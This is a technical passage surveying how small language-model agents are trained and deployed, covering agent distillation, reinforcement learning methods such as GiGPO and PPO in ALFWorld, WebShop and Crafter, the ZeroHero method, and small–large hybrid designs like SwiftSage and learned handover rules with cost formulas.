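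Agent Distillation tested the students on four sets of factual questions, most of which require combining two facts, and four sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average scores over all eight. "Reasoning only" means the student imitated the teacher's written reasoning and had no tools. "Reasoning with documents" means the harness also fetched relevant Wikipedia passages before the student began. The last column includes two improvements to the basic method.

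| Student | Reasoning only | Reasoning with documents | Tools, no training | Agent Distillation | With both improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 13.6 | 15.9 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| 1.5B | 21.2 | 24.6 | 7.9 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| 3B | 27.7 | 28.5 | 21.2 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| 7B | 33.5 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 39.9 | 42.6 |

Without training, the three smallest students did worse with tools than without them, often because they wrote code that the harness could not read. After training, every student did better as an agent than by reasoning alone. With both improvements, each one also scored higher than the next larger student that reasoned without tools, although the 0.5B model only barely did.

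That comparison favours the small models, because only they had tools. The results show that a 3B model with a search engine can replace a 7B model without one, but the larger models still scored higher when all of them were agents. The 32B teacher reached 46.0.

Compared with reasoning alone, the full method added 11 to 16 points on factual questions, depending on the student's size, but only about 3 to 5 points in mathematics. The 3B agent averaged 36.2 on the factual questions, about the same as the 32B teacher without tools (35.8). The larger gain on factual questions fits the idea that small models lack stored facts more than they lack reasoning. However, the smallest models gained no more than the larger ones. Kang and colleagues found that larger students searched more often, while smaller ones tended to rely on the first document even when it lacked the answer.

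In mathematics, code helped most with calculation. On a set of word problems with very large numbers, it raised the 0.5B student's score from 28.6% to 40.8%. On MATH500, a more general set, the 3B and 7B agents scored slightly lower than students that only reasoned. Code often gives a decimal when the question requires an exact answer. In one case, the 3B agent was asked for the angle whose sine is −1/2. Its program correctly printed −0.5236, which is −π/6 as a decimal, but the model converted this to 5π/6.

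### Better examples and fewer broken actions

One of the two improvements changes the teacher's examples. The teacher solved 71.1% of the hard math training problems when it reasoned in text, but only 58.4% as an agent. Kang and colleagues noticed that in text it would start by working out what the problem required, while as an agent it tended to announce a calculation at once. They took the first step of its written reasoning and had the agent continue from there, which raised its score to 67.1%. The student learned from these better examples and didn't need the added opening itself.

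Training on the new examples raised the average by 2.4 points for the 7B student but by only about a point for the others. One reason is that students trained this way searched less and relied more on memory. Kang and colleagues asked a 3B agent who founded the city where the founder of geometry lived. The agent searched for each fact in turn when trained on the original examples, and found Euclid, then Alexandria, then Alexander the Great. When trained on the new examples, it recalled Euclid without searching, looked up where he lived and found a page about Euclid, Ohio. It answered that the city's founder was Moses Cleaveland, a surveyor of the 1790s.

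The mistake shows a limit of replacing stored knowledge with search. Someone who knows that Euclid was an ancient Greek will immediately reject an American suburb. Tools reduce the number of facts a model has to store, but it still needs some background knowledge to phrase a query and recognise a bad result.

The other improvement works while the student is solving a problem. At each step the student writes eight possible actions. The harness runs them all, discards any that cause an error, and chooses an action with the most common result among the rest. This raised the 3B student's average from 34.4 to 36.6 and its score on 90 AIME problems from 7 correct answers to 14. Voting had barely helped in the running-sum experiment, but here the Python interpreter removes some of the wrong candidates before the vote.

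An agent can try eight actions and keep one when the actions are searches or calculations, because these don't change anything outside the agent. For an agent that sends emails or issues refunds, the harness would have to test each action in a copy of the real system.

Kang and colleagues did not test their agents in household simulations or on websites, and the agents took no more than five steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence about finding facts and calculating than about long tasks. All the models came from one family that is now two generations old.

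### Work since 2025

The students in Agent Distillation learned only from the teacher's correct solutions, so they had little practice recovering from their own mistakes. Later work has turned to on-policy distillation. *SOD* (2026) applies it to small agents one step at a time. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) also includes the harness in training.

A student model can learn from a teacher without any change to its parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by where the agent keeps what it has learned. This can be the model itself, a reusable object such as a written skill or a stored program, or the harness.

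Luo and colleagues give the example of an agent that updates a program after a software library has removed a function. The agent replaces the function everywhere, finds that this has broken something else, undoes the change and makes a smaller one that passes all the tests. A student model that imitated the whole record would learn the bad first attempt along with the repair. They propose extracting the general strategy and discarding the details specific to that program. A developer could train the student on the strategy, save it as written instructions, or build a harness that runs every test after each change.

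A rule in the harness takes up none of a small model's parameters and works every time. But it would also help a large model in the same harness, so it may raise the small model's score without narrowing the gap. Training changes the student itself, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly improve the student's core reasoning. They suggest adding reinforcement learning with tools, so that the student then learns from the results of its own actions.

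## Small agents trained for one environment: ZeroHero and its predecessors

Reinforcement learning can train a small model in the environment where it will be used. A developer who needs an agent for one simulated house or online shop can train it there for thousands or millions of steps, while a general model has usually had no training there. Small agents trained this way have outscored much larger models since at least 2024. ZeroHero, a training method from November 2026, is an extreme case. Its agents have as few as 5M parameters and learn even their English from a single environment.

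### Imitation and correction

ALFWorld, the simulated household, comes with 3,553 training tasks and a recorded solution to each. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, Micheli and Fleuret (2021) trained the 345M GPT-2-medium to imitate these solutions. It then completed 95% of 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, writing every command without a list of admissible actions. Qwen3.5 9B, which is 26 times as large, succeeded in 18% of its ALFWorld attempts when Cui and colleagues tested it zero-shot.

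GPT-2 needed many examples to do this well. When trained to imitate only 42 solutions, it completed 40% of the tasks. Micheli and Fleuret then used a simple form of reinforcement learning, letting this version attempt training tasks by itself and training it further on the attempts that succeeded. This raised its score to 60%.

In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) had GPT-4o correct the failed attempts of a student model, Llama 3 8B, so that the student also learned to recover from mistakes. During training, GPT-4o could see where the important objects were and which actions would solve the task, but the researchers instructed it to use this information without revealing it. For example, if the mug is in a particular cabinet, suggesting that the student check the cabinets teaches it something about finding mugs in other houses, while sending it straight to the right cabinet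 does not.

Choudhury and Sodhi compared teachers that relied on the hidden information to different degrees. The student reached 73% with a teacher that used very little of it, 5% with one that used too much, and 91% with one in between.

Before training, Llama 3 8B completed 0.7% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms. It completed 65.7% after imitating demonstrations and 91.8% after several rounds of correction. GPT-4o completed 65.7% without the hidden information. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the trained Llama scored 61.8% and GPT-4o scored 58.4%. Llama probably beat GPT-4o, its teacher, because it learned from corrections based on information that GPT-4o lacked when playing. Llama also improved without a larger teacher, from 65.7% to 82.1% on the room tasks, when it used the hidden information to correct itself.

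### Credit for whole runs and for single steps

In many environments, the only feedback is whether the agent succeeded. There are no solutions to imitate and no hidden information to give a teacher. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common way to learn from this feedback. It compares several attempts at the same task, much as VibeThinker-3B's training did, and reinforces everything the model did in the better ones. This works well for a mathematics problem with one answer. But an ALFWorld run can take 50 steps, and GRPO gives a pointless detour in a successful run as much credit as the step that found the object the agent needed.

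Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, added a comparison between single steps. Their method, GiGPO, first scores each run i as GRPO does:

A_run = (R_i − mean of R over the group) / F,

where R_i is the run's total reward and F is either the standard deviation of the group's rewards or simply 1. GiGPO then looks for moments when the agent was in exactly the same situation, such as the same page of search results, in several runs or more than once in a single run. It compares the actions taken from there by their discounted returns:

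G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t. The discount γ was 0.95, so a reward counts for 5% less with each step of delay. The step's credit is

A_step = (G_t − mean of G over all actions taken from that situation) / F,

and training uses the sum A_run + ω × A_step, with the weight ω set to 1.

Suppose eight runs all buy the right product, for a reward of 10 each. Seven open it directly from the search results and buy it at the next step. The eighth opens a wrong product, goes back, and then opens and buys the right one. Under GRPO, this group provides no training signal, because every run has the same reward. In GiGPO, the eight correct clicks each have a return of 10 × 0.95, or 9.5, and the wrong click has 10 × 0.95³, or about 8.57. The mean is 9.40. With F set to 1, each correct click gets a credit of +0.10 and the wrong one gets −0.82, so the model learns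 to avoid the detour.

The comparison needs no extra runs because agents revisit the same situations, especially early in training, when they often repeat themselves. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the step groups contained at least two actions. Finding and comparing the matches added about half a second to a six-minute training round. However, the method requires situations to match exactly, and a changed advertisement on a live website could prevent that. If no situation repeats, the step credit is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO.

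### What GiGPO achieved at 1.5B and 7B

Feng, Xue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B separately for ALFWorld and WebShop. A typical WebShop request is for a heather-grey tuxedo T-shirt in a youth fit, size 3T, for under $50. The agent has to write a search query, open a product, choose the colour and size, and buy it within 15 steps. It succeeds only if the product meets the whole request.

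Each training run had 150 rounds, and in each round the model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, for a total of 19,200 attempts. At six minutes a round, training the 1.5B model for ALFWorld took roughly 15 hours on two H100 processors. The table gives success rates, with F set to 1 for GiGPO.

| Model | Training in the environment | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 4.1% | 5.2% |
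| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GiGPO | 86.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GiGPO | 90.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | None | 48.0% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 60.3% | 35.9% |

Training mattered far more than size. The trained 1.5B model scored 71 points higher in ALFWorld than the untrained 7B model. When both were trained, the 7B model scored 4 points higher in ALFWorld and 8 points higher in WebShop. Others who retrained the 1.5B model also found a gain from GiGPO. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 75.8% in ALFWorld with GRPO, 85.5% with GiGPO and 90.1% with its own method.

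The large models' scores are less certain. GPT-4o completed 48.0% of ALFWorld tasks here but 65.7% in Choudhury and Sodhi's tests, so the harness makes a considerable difference. Feng, Xue and colleagues' prompt included only the last two observations and actions. The large models probably had the same prompt, which would have left them with no record of where they had searched before that. The small models had the same limit but could learn to work with it during training.

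Both large models are also old. In Cui and colleagues' study, eight of the ten highest-ranked models completed all twelve ALFWorld games zero-shot and without a list of actions, though they were allowed up to 100 steps. A trained 7B model therefore no longer has a clear advantage over the best general models in ALFWorld.

Specialists may still do better on WebShop. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a success rate of 17.2% for Qwen3.5 397B without training on WebShop, about a quarter of the rate for a 1.5B model trained with GiGPO. Training may help so much because the agent has to learn how this shop's search engine and product options behave, which general knowledge doesn't cover.

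### Starting from random weights

The models in these experiments had all learned English, and much else, before their first household task. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) asks how small an agent can be if it learns only what one environment requires. Its agents have 5M, 10M or 50M parameters and start from random weights. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest takes up about 10 MB.

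In the first stage, a much larger model, called the expert, plays in the environment. Sorokin and colleagues keep its successful runs and train the small agent to predict the expert's response at each step from the history up to that point. This is ordinary imitation learning, except that the agent has to learn vocabulary, grammar and strategy all from the same few tens of thousands of responses.

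In the second stage, the agent plays by itself and learns from rewards through PPO (proximal policy optimization). GiGPO compares a run with other runs, while PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward the agent can still expect from its current position. A response's advantage A is how much better things went than the critic expected. Training maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A),

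where ρ is the probability of the response under the updated model divided by its probability when the agent gave it. The clip function keeps this ratio within a narrow range. If ε is 0.2, making a good response twice as likely earns no more than making it 1.2 times as likely, so a few lucky runs can't change the agent too much at once.

Rewards depend only on what the agent does, so its language can deteriorate while its play improves. To prevent this, Sorokin and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the agent from the end of the first stage and add a penalty to the PPO loss:

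loss = PPO loss + β × average of Σ_v P0(v) × ln(P0(v) / P(v)).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in distillation. P0(v) is the frozen copy's probability for token v, P(v) is the current agent's, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the average is over the tokens that count as language. The agent also occasionally returns to imitating the expert's language, with another penalty that keeps its choice of actions from changing. Sorokin and colleagues call the two measures together "reasoning alignment".

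In Crafter, a survival game, Sorokin and colleagues compared responses to the same 64 prompts. After plain PPO, 72% of the responses contained the action marker more than once, compared with 3% after training with reasoning alignment. The plain agent had trained for nearly twice as many steps, which may account for part of the difference. They did not measure whether the agent's explanations made sense, which less repetition does not guarantee.

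### Results in a house, a shop and a survival game

Alfworld-Dialogue uses ALFWorld's household but leaves a detail out of each request, such as where to put the apple or whether to heat it first. The agent can ask up to eight questions in its own words. Qwen3 4B answers them from a fact sheet that the agent can't see. The sheet covers the missing detail, where things are, and how the appliances work. At every step, the agent receives a list of the physical commands that would work.

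The WebShop version has a synthetic catalogue of 1,000 products, while the full benchmark has over 1.1 million. The small agent sees the text of the page but gets no separate list of actions.

In Crafter, the player gathers materials and makes better and better tools while staying alive. The game has 22 achievements, and collecting a diamond is among the hardest because the player must first make several tools. The table covers the agents that play from text.

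| Environment | Agent | Agent's result | Expert | Expert's result | Agent measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfworld-Dialogue | 5M | 74.4% | Gemma 4 26B (4B active) | 67.9% | 134 held-out tasks |
| WebShop | 10M | 67.2% | Qwen2.5 7B, trained with GiGPO | 70% | training runs |
| Crafter | 5M | 15.4 of 22 | Qwen3.8 27B | 12 of 22 | training runs |

The Alfworld-Dialogue result is the most reliable of these, because the agent had not practised the test tasks and the score is an average over three training runs. The agent's lead over the expert is about nine tasks out of 134. On the 60 tasks that Sorokin and colleagues used to track its progress during training, the agent reached 93.3%, so scores from training can be far too high. The WebShop and Crafter figures in the table also come from training.

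The small agents beat the two experts that had no special training for the environment. The WebShop expert, which had been trained on WebShop with GiGPO, did slightly better than the agents. This suggests that the small agents won because of their training in the environment, and that a larger model with similar training would still do better.

Reasoning alignment had mixed effects. In WebShop it raised success from 50.0% to 67.2%, perhaps because the agent kept seeing answers from an expert with knowledge of the shop. In Crafter it added about one achievement. In Alfworld-Dialogue it lowered success on the 60 progress tasks from 93.3% to 83.3%. The 74.4% in the table comes from plain PPO. The Alfworld-Dialogue agent writes only commands and questions, with no reasoning, so the penalty for changing its language also applied to its commands. This may have kept it too close to an expert it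 could otherwise have surpassed.

### A 12.6M agent and GPT-6 Astra

Sorokin and colleagues also trained a 12.6M-parameter Crafter agent that plays from images. It sees the screen, a list of its achievements so far and its own notes from earlier steps, and it writes a short explanation before each action. It first imitated about 4.4 million of an expert's responses, which brought it to 8.96 achievements per game. After 50 million decisions of its own, it averaged 18.48. On BALROG, a public leaderboard for game-playing models, GPT-6 Astra scored 16.90 and Claude Opus 5 scored 15.00, both playing from text descriptions.

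The small agent had far more practice. It trained on 50 million decisions, which would take a person more than a year and a half without sleep at one decision a second. The general models received the game's rules in their prompt but had no comparable training. Further practice helped the agent little. At 100 million decisions it still collected a diamond in only about 29% of games, and after a billion it averaged 19.19.

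The two sides also played from different inputs, images for the small agent and text for the large models, and their games were set up and scored differently. We can't tell which input is easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, averaged only 8.21 on the leaderboard when it played from images, but a network trained on millions of Crafter screens may get more information from them than from a description. When the 5M agent played from text, it averaged 15.03 after the same 50 million decisions, level with Claude Opus 5 and almost two achievements behind GPT-6 Astra.

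### When more parameters did not help

Before any reinforcement learning, Sorokin and colleagues compared agents of three sizes that had imitated the same expert responses. With the largest set of examples for each environment, the results were:

| Agent | Crafter | WebShop | Alfworld-Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | about 8.7 of 22 | 49.6% | 51.5% |
| 10M | about 8.7 of 22 | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| 50M | about 8.7 of 22 | 58.0% | 41.0% |

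In Crafter, the agent's size made almost no difference. In WebShop, going from 5M to 10M parameters added 7 points, and going from 10M to 50M added only 1 more. In Alfworld-Dialogue, the 50M agent did worse than both smaller ones.

A likely reason is lack of data. The Alfworld-Dialogue agents trained on about 63,000 expert responses, repeating them up to 24 times. A larger network can memorise more of its training data instead of learning rules that apply to new tasks. The scores also vary erratically, so it is risky to read much into one comparison. The 10M agent completed 5.2% of household tasks with the smallest set of examples and 7.5% with 8,020 examples, but 67.2% with the full set.

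An agent might still benefit from more than 5M parameters. Only 5M and 10M text agents went on to reinforcement learning, and a 50M agent might have gained more from it than they did. The small agents also depended on imitating successful runs by experts with 7B to 27B parameters, so the method reduces the size of the model that a developer has to run but still needs a large model during training.

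### Training and testing with a list of valid commands

GiGPO's agents, like those in Alfworld-Dialogue, received a list of the admissible actions at every step, which can make up for an agent's mistakes. In one of Feng, Xue and colleagues' transcripts, the trained 7B agent picked up an egg and carried it to the microwave, then wrote that the egg was still on the countertop. But it then chose "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" because that command was in the list.

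Cui and colleagues measured the effect of such help during training. They used the GiGPO software to train Qwen3 8B on four of their collections of text games, with three versions of the prompt. One had no extra information, another included the text the game shows when a player types "help", and the third listed the admissible actions. Each result is the average of three training runs.

The list produced very large gains in ALFWorld and TextWorldExpress. Cui and colleagues conclude that giving an agent this kind of information can raise its success rate by up to 60%. The list brought no similar gain in the TextWorld cooking games and lowered the score in ScienceWorld. Both contain actions that make the task impossible to finish, and the list does not distinguish these from other actions. The ScienceWorld list can also become enormous because it covers every combination of objects that the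 player could use together. Training there took about 54 hours with the list and 22 without it. The help text was useful in every collection except TextWorldExpress, where it only repeats the goal.

Cui and colleagues advise against training with the list because an agent may come to rely on it and fail to generalise. Their results are consistent with this concern, but a direct test would require taking the list away from an agent trained with it.

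*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to such a test. Che and colleagues evaluated the same trained agents in ALFWorld with and without the list. The agents, all versions of Qwen2.5 7B, were trained not on completing household tasks but on predicting what the environment would report after an action, with a reward for coming close to the real report. To test whether accurate predictions were what helped, Che and colleagues also trained one version on reports from other actions and another with rewards decided by a virtual coin flip. Each agent attempted every task 64 times, and the table gives the average success rates.

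| Reward during training | Tested with the list | Tested without the list |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| Predicting the real report | 37.3% | 8.95% |
| Predicting an unrelated report | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Coin flip | 30.4% | 14.3% |

Without the list, every agent lost more than half its success rate, even though the prompt described the forms of the available commands. The untrained model failed to carry out an action in 98% of its steps, compared with 63% when it had the list. The 37.3% score for the agent that learned from real reports is therefore a poor guide to how it would do in a system that doesn't supply such a list.

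Rewards assigned by coin flip, which contained no information, raised the score from 11.5% to 30.4% with the list. The agents trained this way more often weighed several actions before choosing, and the share of steps they spent going in circles fell from 25% to 2%. Random rewards had already improved Qwen models' mathematics scores, so the effect may be peculiar to that family. The result suggests that some of the improvement in other studies of Qwen2.5 comes from breaking bad habits, such as going in circles, rather than from learning about the environment. That can hardly explain most of GiGPO's effect, since GiGPO brought the same 7B model to 90%.

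An agent can also learn to write its own commands instead of choosing from a list. GPT-2-medium completed 95% of ALFWorld tasks this way, and the 10M WebShop agent also writes its own commands. Both had thousands of correct examples from their own environment, so they could learn the exact phrasing it accepts.

### Moving to another environment

Agents trained in ALFWorld usually cope well with new rooms, but new wording is harder for them. Choudhury and Sodhi's 8B student completed 94% of tasks in familiar rooms and 92% in unfamiliar ones. GPT-2-medium's success rate fell from 95% to 57% when people described the goals in their own words, such as "warm up apple to put in fridge" instead of "put a hot apple in fridge", even though the house and the tasks were the same.

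Skills can carry over between similar simulators, as Xu, Zheng and colleagues found when they left one household simulator out of Qwen3.5 4B's training. In an older test with less similar environments, Micheli and Fleuret found that a 117M version of GPT-2, which other researchers had trained on transcripts of many text adventures, could not produce valid commands in ALFWorld.

The ZeroHero agents would probably transfer even less well. Sorokin and colleagues trained a separate agent for each environment and did not test any of them in another. Each agent learned language only from its own transcripts, and its tokenizer is also specific to its task. An agent trained only on text about apples and fridges has had no chance to learn what a tuxedo shirt is, whereas Qwen2.5 7B has already learned such words before it starts training in the shop.

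Training one agent on many kinds of task at once makes learning harder. In Cui and colleagues' training experiment, Qwen3 8B improved steadily in ALFWorld, where the tasks are similar. It learned little or nothing in the three collections with more varied games, even though it trained on each collection separately. They attribute this to rewards that vary so much from game to game that they don't show which of the model's actions helped.

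The alternative is to make it easier to train a new specialist for each environment. Practice on a real website is slow, and some actions, such as deleting an item, can't be undone. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced the environment with a language model trained on recorded runs in it. In their system, DreamGym, this model predicts the result of each of the agent's actions and determines whether the task has succeeded. It also generates new tasks based on ones that are challenging for the agent.

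Chen and colleagues report that agents trained entirely in this imitation did about as well as agents trained with GRPO or PPO in the real environment. Agents that then practiced briefly in the real environment performed over 40% better than agents trained only there, and needed less than a tenth as much real data. Transferring from an imitation of an environment to the original is easier than transferring from a house to a shop, but it could still make specialists practical for a company's own software, where recorded runs are often easier to obtain than a copy of the system that an agent can safely break.

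## A small model that acts and a large model that plans: SwiftSage and Terminus-4B

An agent trained for one environment can still get stuck when something there goes wrong, and a developer can't train it for every possible fault. The developer can also pair it with a large model. In SwiftSage (2023), a small model acts and GPT-4 takes over when the small model has trouble. In Microsoft's Terminus-4B (2026), a large model directs the task throughout and delegates one kind of work to a 4B model.

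### How SwiftSage divides the work

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2023) built the SwiftSage agent for ScienceWorld, the simulator of primary-school science tasks. They trained Flan-T5-large, a 770M-parameter model, to imitate about 62,000 actions from a program that searches the simulator for short solutions. The training examples covered all 30 task types, but the test tasks used new combinations, so a model that had practised boiling water might have to boil tin.

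Before each action, the small model receives the task, its score, its last ten actions with their results, the contents of the room, what it is carrying and the rooms it has visited. Larger versions of Flan-T5 did only slightly better. Lin and colleagues think this is because the simulator uses a small vocabulary.

The small model learned from solutions that contain no mistakes, so it had no examples of how to fix one. When a stove is broken, the small model tends to repeat useless actions. GPT-4 can suggest another source of heat, but it has trouble turning these suggestions into commands the simulator accepts.

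The small model starts, and the harness calls GPT-4 in any of four situations:

- The last five actions have earned no points.
- The small model proposes a command that is not valid at that moment. The harness can check this in advance because the simulator supplies a list of valid commands.
- The small model proposes a critical action, which usually means the command "focus on". Many tasks require the player to focus on the right object, and one wrong choice can end the run.
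- The simulator's reply contains a phrase such as "No known action can match" or "cannot".

The rule about points is the least precise of these. Known solutions to the boiling tasks average 108 actions, and many, such as walking between rooms, may earn no points, so the harness will sometimes call GPT-4 when nothing is wrong. The rule about critical actions is the only one meant to prevent a fatal mistake, but it works only because Lin and colleagues knew which command was dangerous.

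Each call uses two prompts. The first asks GPT-4 five questions:

1. Which objects does the task need, and where might they be?
2. Which of them are still missing?
3. What are the subgoals?
4. Which subgoals are complete, and which comes next?
5. Has the agent made a mistake, and how can it fix it?

The second prompt contains the answers, the forms of the available commands, and an instruction to list actions that would achieve the next subgoal. The list usually has about five actions. The harness carries them out one at a time and returns control to the small model when the list is finished or two actions in a row fail.

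### Boiling water with a broken stove

Lin and colleagues use a broken stove as their example of an unexpected problem. A hypothetical run with this fault shows how the rules work together.

The task is to boil water in a simulator. The small model walks to the kitchen, fills a metal pot at the sink and proposes to focus on the water. The harness holds this command back and calls GPT-4, which confirms that the water is the right substance and returns two actions, to focus on the water and to move the pot to the stove. After these actions, the small model resumes and tries to turn on the stove. The stove doesn't work, so the harness calls GPT-4 again.

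This time GPT-4 answers that the agent has the pot and the water but lacks a working source of heat, and that it should use the oven. Given the second prompt, GPT-4 converts this plan into four commands: open the oven, move the pot into it, turn it on and examine the water. The harness carries them out without calling either model. The small model then takes over and checks the water with a thermometer until it boils. If the agent takes five actions without scoring a point while the water heats up, the harness will call GPT-4 a third time, although the agent only needs to wait.

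### Scores and token use

Lin and colleagues tested SwiftSage on 270 tasks and compared it with three agents that consult GPT-4 before every action. SayCan compares GPT-4's suggestions with the valid commands, ReAct has GPT-4 write out its thoughts, and Reflexion can attempt a task up to four times, using notes on what went wrong in earlier attempts. The prompts for these three agents included one or two complete solutions to tasks of the same type. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and include points for partial progress. Short tasks have known solutions of up to 20 actions, and long tasks have known solutions of more than 50.

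| Agent | Short tasks | Medium tasks | Long tasks | All 30 types | Large-model tokens per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 78.7 | 32.9 | 35.6 | 49.2 | 0 |
| SayCan with GPT-4 | 43.8 | 36.6 | 23.7 | 33.8 | 1,856 |
| ReAct with GPT-4 | 48.8 | 44.0 | 21.1 | 36.4 | 1,971 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 71.5 | 35.4 | 30.2 | 45.3 | 2,983 |
| SwiftSage with GPT-3.5 | 72.8 | 55.3 | 58.0 | 62.2 | not reported |
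| SwiftSage with GPT-4 | 92.2 | 77.8 | 83.0 | 84.7 | 757 |

The 770M model alone scored higher overall than all three GPT-4 agents, though it had trained on every type of task. Adding GPT-4 raised its score on 24 of the 30 task types, made no difference on three and lowered it on three. Some gains were very large, such as from 15 to 97 for boiling a substance and from 9 to 99 for using a thermometer.

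Help from a weaker model sometimes lowered the score. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, the score fell from 78.7 to 72.8 on short tasks and from 94 to 58 on finding a plant. An unnecessary call to the larger model therefore wastes money and can also spoil a task that the small model would have completed.

These results don't show how much of SwiftSage's lead comes from dividing the work. The other agents did not use the five questions or ask for several actions at a time, and GPT-4 alone might have scored much higher with better prompts.

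Overall, SwiftSage used less than half as many GPT-4 tokens per action as the other agents. But when mixing paints into tertiary colours, it used about 6,400 tokens per action, more than any of the three agents that called GPT-4 for every action.

In Cui and colleagues' study, the strongest models of 2026 score above 90 on the ScienceWorld games without a partner model or training for the tasks. A hybrid can hardly improve on that, so the main reason to build one now is to reduce cost.

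### What a call costs

If the harness calls the large model with probability q, the expected cost of a task is

cost of hybrid = c_S + q × c_L,

where c_S is the cost of the small model's work and c_L is the cost of the large model's work when called. If c_L is also what the large model would charge for the whole task, the hybrid is cheaper per attempt as long as q is below 1 − c_S/c_L. With a small model that costs a tenth as much, it can call for help in up to 90% of tasks before the saving disappears.

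Suppose the small model costs $0.02 per task and solves half of all tasks, while the large model costs $0.20 and solves 90%. A well-timed hybrid calls the large model on exactly the tasks the small model would fail, and the large model solves four fifths of them. A late hybrid makes the same number of calls, but only after the small model has used up most of its steps or done something it can't undo, so the large model solves only two fifths.

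| System | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | $0.02 | 50% | $0.04 |
| Large model alone | $0.20 | 90% | $0.22 |
| Hybrid with timely calls | $0.12 | 90% | $0.13 |
| Hybrid with late calls | $0.12 | 70% | $0.17 |

The late hybrid still costs less than the large model in the last column, but that column doesn't account for unsolved tasks. The hybrid costs $0.08 less per task than the large model alone, and its success rate is 20 percentage points lower. It is the better choice only if a solved task is worth less than $0.40 to the user (0.08/0.20).

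*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a rule for deciding during the task. It compares the cost of calling the large model now with the cost of letting the small model finish, and includes the expected loss from failure in both. The agent should call for help when

b < a − E/L + nk/L.

Here b is the small model's chance of success if it continues, a is the large model's chance, E is the cost of calling the large model, L is the loss from a failed task, and n is the number of remaining steps, which cost k each. Suppose a is 0.9, E is $0.20, and ten steps remain at $0.001 each. The agent should call the large model when b drops below 71% if a failure costs $1, or below 14% if a failure costs $0.25. The formula treats a as fixed. If the small model's mistakes also reduce the large model's chance of success, the agent has reason to call earlier.

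The length of the task matters too. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) suggests starting with a small model and switching if the rest of the task turns out to be longer than a crossover length. If one error ruins an attempt and the agent can retry until it succeeds, this length is

n = ln(cost ratio) / ln(p_L/p_S),

where p_L and p_S are the two models' step accuracies. For a large model that costs ten times as much per step and is right 99.5% of the time instead of 98%, the crossover comes at about 152 steps. By then the small model would need about 21 attempts per success, so its advantage on somewhat shorter tasks depends on cheap checking and a fresh start after every failure.

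### Can a small model tell when it needs help?

The rule for calling depends on b, which someone has to estimate. The simplest way is to ask the small model, but Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RPRA*, found that small models judge their own answers poorly. They asked eleven models, from 0.9B to 120B, to predict how another model would grade an answer they had not yet written. The smaller ones typically did no better than random guessing. Predictions improved considerably on most of the five datasets when the prompt included a "report card" with the model's usual grade on each dataset, or when the model was trained to make such predictions. The questions were separate from one another, so it is unclear how well this would work in the middle of a task.

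Models also differ in how confident they must be before they act rather than ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that this threshold differed by 25 percentage points between Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.5 397B. It found no way to predict such differences from model size, so a developer has to measure the threshold for each model. This matters for designs such as *AgentCollab* (2026), in which the small model judges its own progress at every step. If the judgement is negative, the large model takes over for a limited number of steps.

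### Learning when to hand over

A separate program can learn to spot trouble from the small model's behaviour. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) does this for ALFWorld, the simulated household, with Qwen3.5 9B as the small model and Qwen3.6 27B as the large one. Neither model had special training for ALFWorld. If control passes to the 27B model, it stays there for the rest of the task.

To collect training examples, Lei and Huang ran both models from the start of each task. Where the 9B model failed and the 27B model succeeded, a third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the failed run and marked the range of steps at which a handover looked useful and the task could still be saved. From these ranges, a statistical model learned to calculate a score after each step:

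score(t) = π × F(R(t)).

R(t) is the total of warning signs up to step t, such as repeated commands, invalid commands and stalled progress, each with a learned weight. F converts this total into the probability that the right time to hand over has come. π is the estimated chance that the large model would solve the task from the start, so the score stays low for tasks on which the large model would probably fail too. The harness hands over when the score reaches a threshold, which Lei and Huang chose on separate tasks to fit a cost limit.

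In the larger of two ALFWorld studies, this method solved 159 of 274 tasks. Always handing over after 16 actions solved 137 at almost the same cost. The difference is 8 percentage points (95% interval about 3 to 13), so the timing of the handover did matter.

The smaller study, on 134 tasks, lets us compare the pair with each model working alone. Compute here is the number of model calls weighted by model size, so a call to a 4B model counts as 1 and a call to the 27B model counts as 6.75.

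| System | Tasks solved | Average cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B alone | 17 (12.7%) | 102 | 806 |
| 27B takes single steps, then returns control | 42 (31.3%) | 168 | 537 |
| Learned permanent handover | 61 (45.5%) | 165 | 363 |
| 27B alone | 68 (50.7%) | 231 | 454 |

The learned handover cost 20% less per solved task than the 27B model alone but solved seven fewer tasks. It did better than a system that chose one of the two models before starting, which solved 45 tasks at an average cost of 213.

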